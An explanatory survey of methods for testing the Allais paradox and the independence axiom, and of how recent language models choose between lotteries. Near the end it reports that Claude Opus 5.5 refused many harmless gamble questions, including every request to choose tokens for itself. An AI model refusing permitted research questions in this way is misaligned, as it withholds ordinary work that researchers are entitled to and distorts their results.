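Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, use a stricter test that avoids most of these difficulties. They check whether the chooser takes the safe option more than half the time in one problem and less than half the time in the other. Scaling the probabilities doesn't change the sign of d, so noise can lower the share of safe choices from 70% towards 50%, but not below it.

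Let F(x) be the probability of choosing the safe option when its advantage in expected utility is x. The proof holds for any F, logistic or not, that increases with x and has symmetric errors, meaning F(x) = 1 − F(−x), so that F(0) is one half. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that the test remains valid under several other models of noise, including some in which the size of the error varies between problems.

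In Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem, 80% of participants took the sure $3,000. If we treat the group as one noisy chooser, the logistic formula predicts that 59% would take the $3,000 option when both options' probabilities were divided by four, but only 35% did.

The test is deliberately hard to fail, so passing it is weak evidence that a chooser obeys the axiom. A drop from 95% to 51% passes, although logistic noise would explain a drop only to 68%. The amounts offered also affect whether a violation appears. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a chooser who follows prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of Allais choices, in which people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Of the 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities they tried, only 383, about 10%, produced the common ratio reversal. In all of those, the sure amount was within 20% of the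 gamble's expected value. In the rest, one option was so attractive that reducing the probabilities didn't change the choice.

A researcher who tests a language model with one set of amounts and sees no reversal has therefore learned very little. A better test is to raise the sure amount in small steps until the model chooses it half the time, then repeat this with the winning probabilities divided by four. When the model chooses each option half the time, d is zero, and it stays zero after the division, so the axiom requires the model to switch at the same amount in both problems.

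### When one model behaves like several choosers

The 50% test can still go wrong if a model's runs differ in which option they favour. Suppose 60% of runs focus on the guarantee and take the safe option 98% of the time at full probabilities and 73% of the time when the probabilities are cut to a quarter. The other 40% start by computing expected values and strongly favour the gamble. They almost never take the safe option at full probabilities, and take it 2% of the time at the reduced ones. Each group obeys the axiom with logistic noise, but the combined share of safe choices falls from 59% to 45%, crossing the 50% line.

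Echenique and Tserenjigmid discuss this kind of objection, which they take from earlier work on groups of people. They answer that a criterion loose enough to allow every such mixture allows nearly everything. When they simulated another prospect-theory chooser 10,000 times, the loose criterion detected a violation in 3 simulations, while the 50% test detected one in 9,727.

A neater solution is to change the lotteries. *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) keeps the sure $3,000 but pairs it with a gamble that has a 20% chance of $4,000, a 75% chance of $3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. (The paper gives the prizes as 3 and 4.) The second problem is still a 20% chance of $4,000 against a 25% chance of $3,000. In both problems, the option that could pay $4,000 now has an expected value $50 higher than the alternative, whereas in the original pair the gap was $200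 in the first problem and $50 in the second. The difference in expected utility is also the same in both problems, whatever the utility function.

A noisy chooser of this kind then takes the safe option equally often in both problems, and so does any mixture of such choosers. Any reliable gap between the two rates counts against expected utility, even a gap between 90% and 80%. Lim and Strzalecki in effect turn a common ratio problem into a common consequence problem, in which a shared 75% chance of $3,000 becomes a 75% chance of nothing. This test assumes that the error is equally large in both problems. The 50% test doesn't need that assumption, so it makes sense to run both.

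Randomness might also enter through the utilities. In the random expected utility model, the chooser draws a utility function each time and applies it without error. Scaling the winning probabilities by a common factor doesn't change which lottery a given utility function favors, so the choice rates must match exactly in common ratio problems too. A reasoning model whose runs differ only in how cautious they are would fit this model.

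Such a chooser may still not deserve to be called consistent. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) describe a politician who tosses a coin to decide whether to argue as a committed republican or a committed socialist. Each speech is coherent, but most people would not call the politician rational. Similarly, a model could satisfy independence in its overall rates while giving different users opposite advice about the same gamble.

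### Balancing the order of the options

A model may also favour whichever option comes first, or whichever has the letter A. Let b be the size of this bias, in the same units as d. With the safe option first, the model chooses it with probability F(d + b), and with the safe option second, with probability F(d − b). Asking equally often in each order gives the average

½[F(d + b) + F(d − b)]

If d is zero, the average is ½[F(b) + F(−b)], which equals one half because F is symmetric. The average increases with d, so it is above 50% when the model prefers the safe option and below 50% when it prefers the gamble. This holds however large b is, even if b differs between the two problems. If the first option is always labelled A, swapping the order also swaps the letters, so the average corrects for both position bias and letter bias.

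The chooser from before now has a bias that would make it pick the first option 62% of the time if it were indifferent.

| Order of the options | Safe at full probabilities | Safe at a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Safe option first | 79% | 67% |
| Gamble first | 59% | 43% |
| Average | 69% | 55% |

A researcher who always listed the gamble first would see the rate fall from 59% to 43% and wrongly report a violation. Averaging over both orders of the options removes this apparent violation.

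This remedy fails at temperature zero. Each percentage above becomes 100% or 0%, so the averages are 100% and 50%, and the 50% could mean anything from a mild preference to none. A very strong bias causes a similar difficulty at ordinary temperatures, because the average is then close to 50% in both problems and the researcher needs very many runs to tell whether it is above or below 50%.

### How many repetitions

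The unbiased chooser picks the safe option 70% of the time in the first problem and 55% of the time in the second. With 11 answers per question, as in Zurich, it has about a one-in-three chance of choosing, by luck, the safe option in most of its answers to the first problem and the gamble in most of its answers to the second. Lim and Strzalecki point out that a small number of repetitions can lead a researcher to reject an axiom that the chooser follows.

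If each question is asked in 1,000 fresh conversations, which is easy to do with a language model, the same false crossing happens less than once in a thousand attempts. Because one model can supply all the data, there is no need to pool subjects with different tastes, as most human studies do.

Separate conversations also keep the errors in the two answers unrelated. A researcher could match the runs up in any order, so counting pairs adds no information beyond the two rates. In a human experiment the pairs do matter, because they show what the same person chose both times.

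Running one prompt a thousand times shows precisely how the model responds to those amounts and that wording, but it counts as only one test of the axiom.

### Is the common ratio effect in people only noise?

Researchers still dispute whether noise accounts for the human results. In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argued that choices alone reveal little about preferences without strong assumptions about noise. They had 900 people state valuations instead. In the problem above, this would mean stating the sure amount that is exactly as good as an 80% chance of $4,000, then the amount that, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Someone who follows expected utility should give the same figure twice, while someone with an Allais-type preference would give a larger second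 figure. McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic difference. They also gave the same people ordinary pairs of choices, and showed how noise could produce the Allais pattern even in the choices of individuals whose valuations had shown no such preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that valuations have their own biases, because a person has to turn a utility back into money to state one, and this magnifies some errors more than others. For example, let u(x) be the square root of x, so that an 80% chance of $4,000 has a utility of 50.6 and is worth $2,560. If the person misjudges this utility by 3 in either direction with equal probability, their average valuation is $2,569. In the reduced problem, the person has to divide by the 25% chance, which multiplies an error of the same size by four and raises the average valuation to $2,704. Noise alone can therefore produce what looks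 like an Allais preference.

McGranaghan and colleagues knew about this problem with averages, so they also used a test that counts how often one valuation exceeds the other. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this test can also fail, for instance when the errors in a person's two valuations are correlated. Asking a model for each valuation in a separate conversation would address the correlation, but not every other kind of error that can make the test fail.

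How often past experiments show the common-ratio effect depends on the test used. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reviewed 143 experimental designs and found the usual effect in 59%, the reverse effect in 10.5% and neither in the rest. Using the 50% test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the usual effect in 41% of the same designs and the reverse in 7%. Symmetric noise doesn't explain that imbalance. But in the choice data of McGranaghan and colleagues, the same test gives 10% for each direction. Echenique and Tserenjigmid attribute much of the difference to the amounts used, since earlier experimenters had concentrated on problems in which the two options were close in value.

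Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to separate preference from noise. People decide faster when they clearly prefer one option. If, for every time limit, a person chose the safe option within that limit at least as often as the gamble, then they prefer the safe option under a very wide range of noise models. This condition identified a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of people preferred the gamble when the alternative was certain, and between 52% and 65% did when both options were risky. The common consequence effect was smaller and appeared in two of three problems.

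That is good evidence that some people really have the preference, at least for amounts chosen to bring it out. It is compatible with the earlier result of McGranaghan and colleagues, who did not find a systematic preference over a wider range. The method is hard to apply to language models because producing a single letter takes about the same computation whether the choice is easy or hard. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) later mapped both kinds of preference over many amounts and probabilities and found patterns that no prominent alternative to expected utility explains.

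### Violations that a direct check misses

Even without noise, checking the axiom as written can miss a violation. Lim and Strzalecki's first example is the Allais problem. Independence connects the two versions of the problem with the $2,400 and $2,500 prizes only through a third choice, between a 33/34 chance of $2,500 and $2,400 for certain. The experimenter never offers that choice, only two pairs of mixtures made from its options. A program that searches the recorded choices for a preference and a mixture that contradicts it will find nothing to compare and will pass the data, even though no utility function fits Allais choices. Data can pass this sort of check on every axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern and still have no expected-utility representation.

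Lim and Strzalecki compare lotteries by subtracting the safe option's probability of each prize from the gamble's. At either value of z, the differences are +33 percentage points for $2,500, −34 for $2,400 and +1 for $0. Under their "strong independence" axiom, the choices in two problems must agree if the differences in one are a positive multiple of those in the other. The multiple is 1 in a common consequence problem and 1/4 in the common ratio problem above.

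With more than two choices, even this isn't enough. Suppose a model prefers $1,000 for certain to a 50% chance of $2,000, and $2,000 for certain to a 50% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 25% chance of $4,000 to $1,000 for certain. An expected-utility chooser could make any two of these choices but not all three, because the first two make u(1,000) more than half of u(2,000), and therefore more than a quarter of u(4,000), which contradicts the third.

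A researcher can use a computer to check whether any one set of utilities fits all the choices. Each choice is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities, and standard software solves such systems quickly. Lim and Strzalecki note that this is easier than checking their axioms one arrangement at a time.

The researcher still has to choose the lotteries carefully. If the prizes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the same prize almost never appears twice, and some utility function will fit any set of choices. Lim and Strzalecki confirmed this on choices13k, the largest public collection of human choices between lotteries, which uses randomly drawn problems. They found no violations of expected utility among 4,741 people, and no possible set of answers to those questions would have produced one. (Some answers would violate the theory if it also required that more money is always better,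 but Allais choices violate it even without that requirement.) Running a language model through thousands of random lotteries would also fail to show whether it follows independence.

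## Do language models violate independence in textbook lottery problems?

Early tests on OpenAI's models gave conflicting results. In 2023 a workshop paper, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, reported that GPT-3.5 broke the independence axiom in Allais's problem. A year later, Nobandegani and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed it. Both models are obsolete, and research on newer ones mostly concerns how much risk they take, which is a separate question from whether they follow the axiom.

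### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

The version of GPT-3.5 in the workshop test, text-davinci-003, made the opposite of the Allais choices, taking the gamble only when the alternative was certain. Such a result is hard to distinguish from noise without many repetitions.

GPT-3 seems to have erred in the opposite direction. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) recounts earlier experiments in which GPT-3 showed the certainty effect, the extra preference for a guaranteed prize that leads people to make Allais choices. In later experiments, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o showed weaker biases. When two closely related models err in opposite directions, neither result is likely to reflect a lasting feature of language models.

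Some early work also defined rationality in a way that has little to do with the axiom. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) gave models a version of Kahneman and Tversky's certainty problems and counted the option with the highest expected value as the rational choice. By that standard, a model that takes the safe option in both problems is irrational, even though its choices satisfy independence.

### GPT-4's calculation

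GPT-4 chose the gamble, option A, in all four problems that Nobandegani and colleagues gave it. Each time, it calculated both expected values and chose the option with the larger one.

| Problem | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Did GPT-4 mention a reason to play safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common consequence, B certain | $2,409 | $2,400 | Yes |
| Common consequence, neither certain | $825 | $816 | No |
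| Common ratio, B certain | $3,200 | $3,000 | Yes |
| Common ratio, neither certain | $800 | $750 | No |

In the first problem, GPT-4 wrote that "from a purely mathematical and rational perspective, I should choose Gamble A". Nobandegani and colleagues point out that this reasoning uses expected utility with the simplest possible utility function, u(x) = x.

The last column of the table is less reassuring, because in both problems with a guaranteed prize, GPT-4 wrote that a risk-averse person might prefer that prize. It still chose the riskier option each time, once writing "I would consider myself to be more risk-tolerant". When neither option was certain, it didn't mention risk aversion. If that consideration had changed its choice on another run, it would have done so only in the problems with a guaranteed prize, and GPT-4 would have made Allais choices. Nobandegani and colleagues ran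 the model at temperature zero, so they couldn't see how often that might happen.

GPT-4's method also needs known probabilities. In the Ellsberg problem, which leaves some of them out, GPT-4 did violate expected utility theory.

### Why expected value is enough

The expected value of a mixture is the mixture of the expected values. So for any lotteries L, M and N, and any α between 0 and 1,

EV(αL + (1−α)N) − EV(αM + (1−α)N) = α × [EV(L) − EV(M)]

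The shared part N cancels, and α is positive, so the two differences have the same sign. A person who always takes the higher expected value, or a spreadsheet set up to do so, therefore makes the choices that independence requires whenever the expected values differ. This rule is enough to pass any Allais test, and following it doesn't require accepting the axiom or even having heard of it.

This limits what we can learn from GPT-4's four answers. A model that endorses independence and applies it would make the same choices in the textbook problems as one that rejects independence in conversation but computes expected values whenever it is given a gamble.

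A cautious chooser can follow independence without maximizing expected value, so the informative cases are those in which a model departs from expected value. Such a model might be applying a consistent degree of caution or making Allais choices, and only a suitable pair of problems can distinguish the two.

Other tests of coherence are even weaker evidence about independence. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews such tests and describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. The model averaged above 0.997 on a scale where 1 means that the choices fit some utility function, exactly or with negligible error. People scored lower in comparable experiments. But the utility function in this test can take almost any form. A person who makes Allais choices can still rank all lotteries consistently, as Allais himself required, so a model could score very well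 on the budget test and still violate independence.

### A test with a plainly better option

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested independence more directly, along with the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, in several families of models with written reasoning switched on or off. In the independence test, each model chose between two lotteries, L and M, then between mixtures of each with a third lottery, N. The score was the share of cases in which the preference stayed the same.

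Models that reasoned before answering scored higher across the set of axioms. Tak and colleagues present the scores in charts and do not state the figures for independence in the text. Andrews summarises the overall result by saying that violations were widespread, but substantially fewer when models used additional reasoning.

The published sample question gives reason to doubt that models without written reasoning tend to make Allais choices. In it, option A pays $30 with probability 67% and $10 with probability 33%, while option B pays $20 or $10 with the same probabilities. The prompt includes the instruction "Your goal should be to maximize your monetary gain."

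Here L is $30 for certain, M is $20 for certain, N is $10, and α is 0.67. The expected values are $23.40 for A and $16.70 for B, but the choice doesn't require calculating them, because A offers the same chances as B with a bigger top prize. Under expected utility theory and every well-known alternative to it, anyone who prefers more money should choose A. Allais's own view of rationality also rules out B. A model that picks $30 over $20 and then picks B has misread the question or lost track of the answer format, not shown a preference for certainty.

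The instruction to maximise money causes a similar problem when the questions are less obvious. Tak and colleagues say they needed to know in advance how a model would rank L and M to build the mixtures, so they told it what to aim for in the tests of independence and continuity. A model that obeys will usually compute expected values, and it then satisfies independence by the algebra above. The test therefore measures whether the model can follow an instruction and do arithmetic. That is useful to know if the model advises people on money, but the score is poor evidence of whether the model has Allais preferences or has accepted the axiom.

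A reasoning transcript from the same paper shows how a model can go wrong for reasons unrelated to risk. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, whether it preferred $20 or $30. The model wrote at length that an AI cannot receive money, that the question might be a trick, and that "I should respond with Indifferent". It then answered B, the $30. If a model's reasoning can reach the wrong conclusion on a question this simple, some of its failures on lotteries probably have the same cause.

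Experimenters face this problem with people too. *Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) tested all the expected utility axioms on individual participants. For the vast majority, violations of independence were small compared with violations of consistent ordering or of the rule against choosing plainly worse lotteries. An experimenter who scores only independence could easily mistake a more basic failure for a violation of independence. Questions like the $30 and $20 one would work well as a separate check, with the results kept out of the independence score.

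### Probability weights and emotional prompts

Tak and colleagues also ran experiments without telling the models what to aim for, and these are more useful here. The models chose between sure amounts of $10 to $100 and gambles with a 30% to 70% chance of winning. Each gamble's expected value was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount. With written reasoning enabled, Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher.

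They then estimated how much weight the model gives to a stated probability p, using the formula

w(p) = exp(−β × (−ln p)^α)

When α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p and the chooser weights outcomes by their stated probabilities. In prospect theory the weights follow a curve, so that the step from 80% to 100% counts for more than the step from 20% to 25%. For Qwen3-4B the curve was nearly straight, which is indirect evidence that it would not make Allais choices, at least on problems of this size. Tak and colleagues did not pair the gambles in a way that would confirm this.

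When told to act afraid, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, however good the odds, and the curve bent sharply. When told to be angry, it took some gambles with a lower expected value than the guaranteed sum. Yet its scores on the axiom tests fell only modestly. A model that always takes a guaranteed sum might still satisfy independence if it also takes the safer of two risky options. The gambling experiment always included a guaranteed sum, so it doesn't show whether Qwen3-4B would do so when told to act afraid.

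### Gambles drawn on a triangle

A different approach is to map a model's preferences over many gambles that share the same prizes. Take a low, a middle and a high prize, with probabilities p, 1 − p − q and q. Every such gamble is a point inside a triangle, and its expected utility is

p·u(low) + (1 − p − q)·u(middle) + q·u(high)

Suppose someone raises the chance of the low prize by a small amount Δp. To keep the gamble equally good, the chance of the high prize has to rise by

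Δq = Δp × [u(middle) − u(low)] / [u(high) − u(middle)]

Neither p nor q appears in the fraction, so the exchange rate is the same everywhere in the triangle and equally good gambles lie on parallel straight lines. The two versions of a common consequence problem are the same move from different starting points, so Allais choices are possible only if the lines are not parallel.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) drew this kind of map for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model. The map matched neither the parallel lines of expected utility nor the curves of prospect theory. This is some evidence that the model, which had not been told to maximise money, violates independence. But the comparison of shapes is rough, and a small model could produce an irregular map through noise or by choosing plainly worse gambles.

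*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) also found differences between models. When probabilities were stated as numbers, prospect theory described some models' choices adequately but not others'. Larger models generally behaved more as prospect theory predicts, which is some evidence against the idea that models simply approach expected value as they improve. The paper advises researchers to check that the theory fits a model before treating the estimated weights as a preference. The same caution applies to the nearly straight curve for Qwen3-4B.

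### Newer models and risk neutrality

In the largest recent study, *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, a made-up currency, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. They repeated each choice 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble to the sure option. A risk-neutral chooser switches at 10, the gamble's expected value, and a cautious one switches lower.

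GPT-4.1 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, averaged over several ways of asking. Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality. Their sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that gambles rather than take 9 tokens but accepts 10 has a switching point of about 9.5.

They argue that newer models make risk-neutral choices because they compute expected values. Older GPT models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all eleven choices at once, both of which make the calculation easier. Models also became less sensitive to wording as they became more risk-neutral, which fits this explanation because the result of the calculation doesn't depend on how the question is worded.

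*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found much the same in GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano. These models took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed expected value less closely, taking the gamble 83.5% and 10.8% of the time, respectively. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a related split between reasoning models and conversational ones.

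Results look different when a model can't calculate before answering. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) required twelve models to choose among investments with a single token, given each investment's average return and the spread around it. All twelve were risk-averse. They also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, since adding a plainly worse third investment could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. That principle is separate from the independence axiom, and investments described only by an average and a spread can't form an Allais problem.

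Risk neutrality also weakens at high stakes. With gambles worth $10 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral, but at $10 million it accepted a sure amount about 8% below the expected value. Over the same range, the discount for Claude Sonnet 5 grew from 10% to 24%. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that even the steadiest models have not adopted expected value as a general policy. Expected value therefore might not keep a model consistent in Allais's original problems, which used very large prizes.

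### Why coin flips do not test the axiom

Every choice in the Rethink Priorities study was between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. Testing the independence axiom requires pairing such a choice with a second one, which the study never did.

GPT-4.1's average of 7.57 could be explained in more than one way. One possibility is that each extra token is worth less to it than the one before, with a utility function of about u(x) = x^0.713. Another is that it values tokens in proportion to their number but gives a 50% chance a weight of only 38%. The weighting formula produces that weight when α is 0.65 and β is 1.23. With the same settings, it gives an 80% chance a weight of 63%, a 25% chance a weight of 22%, and a 20% chance a weight of 19%.

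Applied to Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem, with dollars in place of tokens, the two explanations predict different behaviour.

| | Curved utility | Weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount as good as a 50% chance of 20 tokens | About 7.6 | About 7.6 |
| $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000 | 25% chance of $3,000 | 20% chance of $4,000 |
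| Consistent with independence? | Yes | No |

The chooser with weighted probabilities values the 80% chance of $4,000 at about $2,520, so it takes the sure $3,000. In the reduced problem, it values the chance of $4,000 at about $760 and the chance of $3,000 at about $660, so it switches to the chance of $4,000. Choices between a coin flip and a sure amount cannot distinguish this chooser from the one with curved utility, even with thousands of repetitions.

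### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5, made by Anthropic, was the main exception to risk neutrality among the leading models. It was also the most sensitive to context, switching at 9.10 tokens when choosing for itself, 7.98 when choosing for a person and 9.48 when choosing for another AI. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in all three cases.

Mikaelson and colleagues then replaced the bare gambles with thirteen short scenarios on subjects such as medicine, farming and an AI's own access to computing power. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one of these, it chose how many of its decisions it could make without human review. It took a guaranteed 14 in 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10, writing, "I don't think expected autonomy is the right thing to optimize here." In versions that guaranteed 34 in 100, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash compared the 34 with the gamble's average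 of 45 and took the gamble.

After Mikaelson and colleagues allowed for the size of the gamble, a scenario or a stated beneficiary shifted the behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 in at most one of 21 conditions. The exception was a pension fund investment. Among the models' predecessors, behaviour shifted in 13 conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 for GPT-4o. Most of the older models could already calculate expected value, and stated it even when they chose against it. Newer models more often ignored the scenario. Among answers that followed expected value, 35% of GPT-4o's never engaged with the scenario, compared with 93% of GPT-5.6's.

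None of this means that Opus 5 violates independence. A pension fund that returns 2% may be unable to pay its members, and a chooser who counts that as part of the outcome can turn down the gamble while maximising expected utility. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that some cautious choices were very stable. When the models were told that a low result would close a bridge or lead to a bank's seizure, rewording the scenario barely changed where they switched. Stable behaviour therefore does not prove that a model is computing expected values.

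On the simple token gamble, though, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models. Mikaelson and colleagues measure stability by the standard deviation of the switching point across repeated runs, which was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reversing the order of the options moved Opus 5's switching point by 0.95 tokens, and showing the eleven choices together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. Neither change affected the other three models. Mikaelson and colleagues write that Opus 5 was "substantially more stable than the other models", but this is almost certainly a slip, since they describe the others as nearly free of instability in the same paragraph.

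For this reason, an Allais test on Opus 5 would need to present the options in both orders. Even that might fail on its successor, Opus 5.5, which refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. It refused every time it was asked to choose tokens for itself, and in some conditions it refused up to a third of the gambles presented without a story. On the question about autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. If a researcher dropped the refusals, almost all the remaining answers would come from one order, so averaging them would no longer remove the order bias. The safety filter that blocked Opus 5.5's answers did not report a reason. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused these kinds of question.

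### When the expected values are equal

Most models seem to favour certainty when a gamble and a sure option have the same expected value. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, most of the models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of such trials. A switching point of 9.5 in the token experiment also suggests this preference, because a model with that score accepts 10 sure tokens over a gamble worth 10 on average.

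A tie of this kind would make a sharper Allais problem than the usual amounts. Suppose a model chooses first between $3,200 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, then between a 25% chance of $3,200 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Both options have an expected value of $3,200 in the first problem and $800 in the second. A model that breaks ties in favour of a guarantee takes the $3,200 in the first problem, but the second offers no guarantee. If it then chooses the chance of $4,000, it has made Allais choices, and it could do so while maximising expected value in every problem where the options' expected values differ. If it instead breaks ties in favour of the better chance of winning, it chooses the $3,200 option both times and obeys the axiom.

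## Do model choices change when the lottery is disguised?

Many language models choose differently when the same lottery is presented in a different way. This matters for tests of the independence axiom because the classic problems are well known. Kahneman and Tversky's $2,400 and $2,500 gambles appear in textbooks, lecture notes and many papers, usually with what most people choose and why those choices conflict. If a model was trained on a large part of the public internet, its training data almost certainly included them.

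A model could therefore give a consistent pair of answers from memory. It could also recall the Allais choices, since the same texts report that most people take the sure amount in the first choice and the riskier gamble in the second. GPT-4's written calculations don't rule out recall, because Nobandegani and colleagues used the original amounts and the published discussions include the calculations. A disguised choice keeps the structure of an Allais problem but changes the familiar wording, amounts or layout, so the model can't simply repeat a published answer.

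### What each disguise removes

A researcher can disguise a lottery in several ways, all of which have side effects.

| Change | What the model loses | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| New amounts | An exact match with published problems | The options may no longer be close in value |
| A story in place of a gamble | The look of an experiment | The story may add reasons to be careful |
| Outcomes with no money value | An expected value to compute | The researcher doesn't know how far apart the outcomes are |
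| Words such as "likely" in place of percentages | Exact probabilities | The model may read the words in an unexpected way |
| A list of past results | Stated probabilities | The results may not match the true odds |
| Shared outcomes split or merged | The familiar layout | The number of winning lines changes |

Changing the amounts is the weakest way to disguise a lottery. Ge and colleagues altered the classic problems to make memorized answers less likely, but one of their pairs offers a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96. A model could easily recognize this pair, because it keeps Kahneman and Tversky's percentages and divides their amounts, $2,500 and $2,400, by 25.

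Disguising a lottery as a story doesn't prevent a model from calculating if the outcomes are still numbers. When Mikaelson and colleagues asked models how many of their decisions they should make without human review, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the averages. A model that always chooses the option with the higher expected value satisfies independence whether or not it accepts the axiom. A more informative disguise would use outcomes that the model can rank but can't average.

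### Two routes for a sculpture

The ticket problem with z = $2,400 can become a question about shipping:

> A museum is lending a sculpture to an exhibition abroad. The northern route has a 33% chance of getting it there the evening before the opening, a 66% chance on the morning of the opening, and a 1% chance after the exhibition has closed. The southern route is certain to get it there on the morning of the opening. Which route should the museum use?

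In a separate conversation, the model gets the version that corresponds to z = $0:

> A museum is lending a sculpture to an exhibition abroad. If sent by the northern route, the sculpture has a 33% chance of arriving the evening before the opening and a 67% chance of arriving after the exhibition closes. If sent by the southern route, it has a 34% chance of arriving on the morning of the opening and a 66% chance of arriving after the exhibition closes. Which route should the museum use?

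A model makes the Allais choices if it picks the southern route in the first version and the northern route in the second. To see the part that the two routes share, suppose that customs officers inspect 66 of every 100 shipments and that an inspection causes the same delay on either route.

| Route | Fog, no inspection (1 in 100) | Clear, no inspection (33 in 100) | Inspection (66 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
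| Northern, first version | Too late | Evening before | Morning of opening |
| Southern, first version | Morning of opening | Morning of opening | Morning of opening |
| Northern, second version | Too late | Evening before | Too late |
| Southern, second version | Morning of opening | Morning of opening | Too late |

The model has no sum of money to calculate, but expected utility theory still applies. Let an arrival the evening before be worth 1, an arrival after closing be worth 0, and an arrival on the morning of the opening be worth m. In both versions,

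EU(northern) − EU(southern) = 0.33 − 0.34m

The northern route is better in both versions if m is below 33/34, and worse in both if m is above it.

A museum that would gain almost nothing from the extra evening should choose the southern route in both versions, so if a model does the same, its choices provide no evidence about Allais preferences. The researcher therefore has to find the chance of clear conditions at which the model is undecided. If clear conditions occur k times in 100 and fog 34 − k times, the difference in expected utility between the routes becomes k/100 − 0.34m. The researcher raises k in each version until the model picks each route half the time. Independence requires this k to be the same in both versions, while an Allais preference would require a higher k when the southern route's outcome is certain.

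The story adds accountability, which the tickets lacked. A museum director who turned down a guaranteed arrival and missed the exhibition would have to justify that choice. If a model counts this as part of the outcome, the two versions no longer have the same outcomes, so one story is not enough. A researcher could add stories without accountability, such as one about a hiker choosing between two paths to a viewpoint.

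Some evidence suggests that at least one small model uses related processes for abstract gambles and real-world risks. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* used Gemma-2-9B's choices between gambles to find a direction in its internal activity linked to risk-taking. Shifting the activity along that direction changed how readily the model gambled and how risky it rated real events such as cheating on an exam. This doesn't show that the model would make the same choice in a gamble and in a story with the same odds and payoffs.

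### Odds shown as past results

Ge and colleagues compared choices made from stated odds with choices made from lists of past results, in 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of options, each once with gains and once with losses.

| Riskier option | Safer option | Expected values |
|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
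| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Ge and colleagues either gave a model the payoffs and their probabilities or showed it 20 or 100 payoffs that a computer had drawn using those probabilities. They also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice, which made 324 questions per model. They asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.

The researchers compared the models' answers with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the option with the higher expected value. For each question, they recorded how often a model picked a particular option, then correlated these rates with the imaginary chooser's answers. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together from question to question, and 0 means they are unrelated.

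The leading reasoning models in the study (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors) had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with the expected-value chooser. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5. The people's correlation was only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked problems on which people are known to depart from expected value. The conversational models' choices weren't much like people's either, with Claude Haiku 4.5 having the highest correlation with them, at 0.42.

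Showing past results instead of odds moved all seven of these models away from expected value and towards the human answers. The change was large for the conversational models and modest for the reasoning models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than the other two. Most smaller reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights also changed a lot, so training a model to reason doesn't make its choices independent of the format. People, by contrast, chose more in line with expected value when they saw past results.

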